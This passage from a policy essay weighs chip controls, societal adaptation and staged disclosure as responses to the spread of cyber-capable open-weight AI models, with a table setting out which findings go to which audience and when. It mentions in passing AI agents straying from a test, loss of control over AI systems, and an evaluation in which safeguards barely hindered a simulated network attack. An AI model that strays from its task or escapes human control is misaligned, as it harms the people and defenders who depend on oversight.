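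Belfield discusses three objections to controls: they encourage smuggling and cheaper training methods, divide the world into states that may have a technology and states that may not, and could increase tension with China. In 2024 Belfield could cite assessments that smuggling was fairly small, but Epoch AI's later median estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of Chinese compute makes the smuggling objection much stronger. Belfield has a better answer to the objection about tension with China, because existing American controls deny China advanced chips, while the agreement would at least offer a way to earn them.

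The uranium comparison is weakest for misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that enforcing nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. A group needs comparably scarce chips to train a frontier model, but not to download one. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that nuclear-style safeguards are no longer enough once capable models run on local hardware, because nobody can detect misuse or enforce a model's safeguards there.

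Toner's distinction between targets helps to clarify what such a treaty could do. Chip controls could limit how many states and companies can train the next frontier model, and might give inspectors a way to check an agreement between the United States and China. But they could not keep the abilities of an existing open-weight model from a criminal group for long. Belfield also concedes that the case for the treaty would be much weaker if developers could reach the frontier with far less compute. For now the frontier seems to require enormous data centres, so the proposal remains useful for the limited purpose of controlling frontier training.

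### Preparing instead of restricting

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that limits block helpful uses along with harmful ones. It recommends that societies complement such limits by reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Defenders can prevent harmful uses, block attacks or recover from them. A hospital, for example, could take its scanners off the public internet, install software fixes sooner and keep a backup of patient records that an intruder can't reach.

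These measures have a practical advantage over a treaty, because a hospital in Kenya can take them without permission from Washington or Beijing. They also work against both human hackers and AI agents that stray from a test. But they are expensive, and the countries with the weakest defences usually have the least money. Toner says adaptation is not a promising answer to a loss of control over AI systems.

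Restriction and preparation depend on each other. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, such as keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents lag behind. Delay only postpones the harm if nobody uses the time to strengthen defences, but without any delay that work starts too late. I would give more weight to delay for biological capabilities, where defences take years, and more to preparation for cyber capabilities, where a fix can reach millions of computers within weeks of its release.

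### Who gets the head start

Open-weight developers and their supporters object that warnings about proliferation benefit the companies that issue them. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* criticises frontier labs for presenting open models as dangerous and their own closed models as the defence. A company that sells access to a closed model gains when governments discourage free alternatives. Its measurements may still be correct, but this conflict of interest is a reason to want independent tests.

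The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the lack of visible harm also weakens the case for banning open models. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert had found no serious attacks publicly attributed to it. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to trace it. An attacker who runs a model on private hardware also leaves no record with the developer, so investigators may never learn which model was involved.

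For countries without frontier models, dependence may be the greater worry. All 12 launch members of Project Glasswing are American, and the June restrictions showed that the US government could cut off foreign users. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded. Such models also cost less. According to AISI, one full attempt at its 32-step network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Low prices help attackers as much as they help poorly funded defenders check their own systems.

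Foreign users still gain something from a restricted release, because when an American company fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. This benefit doesn't extend to software that only one country uses, such as a national hospital records system. The defenders of that system need to either get access to the model or have someone with access look for flaws on their behalf.

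States that restrict a model could make the limits fairer by tying each to a named capability and an end date. Once independent tests show that an open-weight model has the same capability, keeping the closed model from foreign defenders no longer prevents proliferation. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, the case for keeping Mythos Preview from German hospitals became very weak in September. A shared assessment would let Germany make that argument with evidence the United States had already accepted.

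### Findings that help attackers

Evidence that helps defenders prepare can also help others copy or misuse a capability. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview while withholding the model from general sale. Governments could use the card to plan, but it was also evidence to every other developer that a model could reach this level, which makes it easier to justify spending money on trying to match it.

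Publishing a lag has a similar drawback. In its comparison, AISI named the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, estimated what a long attack costs to run and noted that safeguards barely interfered. A criminal could use this information to choose a model. The additional harm is probably small, because developers already advertise their own benchmark scores and prices. Defenders who don't follow AI closely would otherwise struggle to find the same information. AISI also reported only success rates, levels of difficulty and how many steps each model completed, and left out instructions for completing those steps, which an attacker would want most.

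Assessors could apply the same test to every detail in a joint report, asking whether it would change what a defender does and whether it would change what an attacker can do. For example, a hospital needs to know that it should install an update before March, but not how the attack works. Details that help both sides should go first to defenders who can act on them.

| Audience | What it receives | When a wider audience can have it |
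|---|---|---|
| The public and all governments | The capability in general terms, the confidence in it, the likely date of wide availability and the repairs to make first | Immediately |
| National cyber agencies and operators of essential services | The kinds of system at risk, and tools for finding and fixing flaws | Once most operators have installed the fixes |
| The maker of the affected software | The specific flaw | Once a fix is available |
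| Testing institutes | Prompts, transcripts and test questions | Once institutes stop using the test, if the contents are harmless |

Anthropic already does something like this when it gives trusted security teams its tools for finding flaws on request. The same principle applies to disclosure between rivals, but here the purpose is to keep details from criminals. American and Chinese institutes could therefore both belong to the most trusted group if their governments allowed it.

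The grades work better for cyber capabilities than for biological ones. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the fix, so institutes can eventually publish nearly everything. Knowledge that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, because human bodies can't be updated the way software can. Reports on biological capabilities may therefore never go beyond a general conclusion, which states outside the trusted group would have to accept largely without seeing the evidence.

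Secrecy also leaves defenders less time to prepare. In the seven-month timeline, the defenders had 27 days to spare. If the states with access to the evidence kept even the general warning to themselves for 30 days, every hospital outside the trusted group would still be installing fixes when the open-weight model appeared.
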